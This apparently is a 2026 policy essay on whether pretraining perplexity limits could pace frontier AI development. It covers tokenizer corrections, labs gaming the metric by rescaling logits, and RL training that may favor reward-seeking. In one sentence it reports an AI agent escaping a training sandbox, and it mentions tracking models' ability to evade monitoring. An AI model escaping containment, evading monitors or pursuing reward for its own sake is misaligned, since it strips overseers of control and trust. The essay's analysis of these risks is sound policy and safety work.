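The break in the trend suggests that forecasts by date can be unreliable. Extending the line from 2022 to 2025 would have implied that a fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years, but at the newer rate it takes less than eight months. OpenAI may still have predicted its own runs accurately, because a lab knows the size, data and methods of its next model, which an outsider extending a trend does not. OpenAI also measured the scores on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible.

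Comparing losses between laboratories also requires a correction, because the loss is averaged per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a document, one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 1.0 and one that splits it into 1,250 tokens scores 0.8. This is one of the easier problems to fix, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference.

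### What a loss limit would miss

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it. As 凤凰网 reports, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A loss limit could therefore stop GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

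OpenAI's history over a longer period supports this. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise nearly twice as fast during those years. It dates the change to April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Capabilities thus sped up almost two years before the acceleration in loss.

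Even where loss tracks general strength, nobody has shown how to infer particular skills from it. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and says labs may not be testing for them. At the pace since February 2026, a model would cross that range in about seven weeks. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

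Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily make their models' scores worse without making the models weaker. For example, a lab could halve all the output logits. If only two tokens were possible, one with a probability of 0.90 would drop to 0.75, and the loss on it would rise from 0.11 to 0.29. The model would still rank every token in the same order, and doubling the logits would undo the change. An auditor could catch this particular trick by rescaling the logits before measuring the loss.

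Other tricks would be harder to find. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favor the limit, and Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. That seems right for accidental gaming, but it offers little reassurance about a lab that cheats on purpose.

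Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

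### Predicting traits

If reinforcement learning shapes much of what a model is inclined to do, safety forecasts need a theory of how that training works. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

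Counting updates makes the prediction plausible. If a lab runs 1,000 updates on one environment, training can reinforce a trick specific to that environment 1,000 times. If it spreads the same updates over 100 environments, training can reinforce each such trick only ten times, but it can still reinforce a strategy that earns reward in every environment 1,000 times. This simplified count leaves out how often the model tries each strategy.

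The framework is roughly where signal propagation theory was before anyone had compared that theory's predictions with large runs. It predicts the direction of change, but a safety forecast would also need to specify how strong a trait becomes and in which situations it appears, and the loss does not show either. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, and even a perfectly accurate loss forecast would have given no warning of the escape.

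### Whether a troubled run leaves a mark on behavior

No published experiment appears to have tested whether loss spikes, rollbacks or silent faults change a model's later behavior, such as its honesty. The closest results concern loss and benchmark scores. The loss spikes in BioMatrix's training left its loss essentially unchanged, but Hofmann and Mäder's bursts of high learning rate left a lasting penalty.

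A rollback should presumably leave few lasting effects, because it discards the damaged weights. A silent fault is more likely to have them, because it acts over thousands of updates and can remain in the finished model. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a checkpoint from before a fault, one with the fault and one without, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. They would need several seeds for each copy.

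### Foresight and scale

Stability research makes training runs easier to predict, which helps anyone who wants to enforce a limit or schedule a safety test. If fewer runs fail, loss forecasts are correct more often, and a deviation from the forecast is a clearer sign of a fault.

Work that makes training more predictable also makes larger and more aggressive runs possible. Query-key normalization, for example, made attention logits more predictable and let Google train its 22-billion-parameter vision model. It would be hard to get one benefit without the other. Research on monitoring and public records of failed runs probably help forecasting more than scaling, while new architectures and optimizers probably help scaling more, but nobody has measured either effect.

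Training failures do not slow AI progress much. Lifland's team modeled the six-week delay that Anthropic announced for its next pretraining run and found it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. If that is roughly right, preventing failures that delay a lab by a few weeks would bring those capabilities forward only slightly.

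Methods that lower the loss for the same compute matter more, and a perplexity limit would not stop labs from developing them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these improvements would accumulate unused, and that a lab that broke the limit, or anyone who stole them, could then use them. The improvements would include more stable designs.
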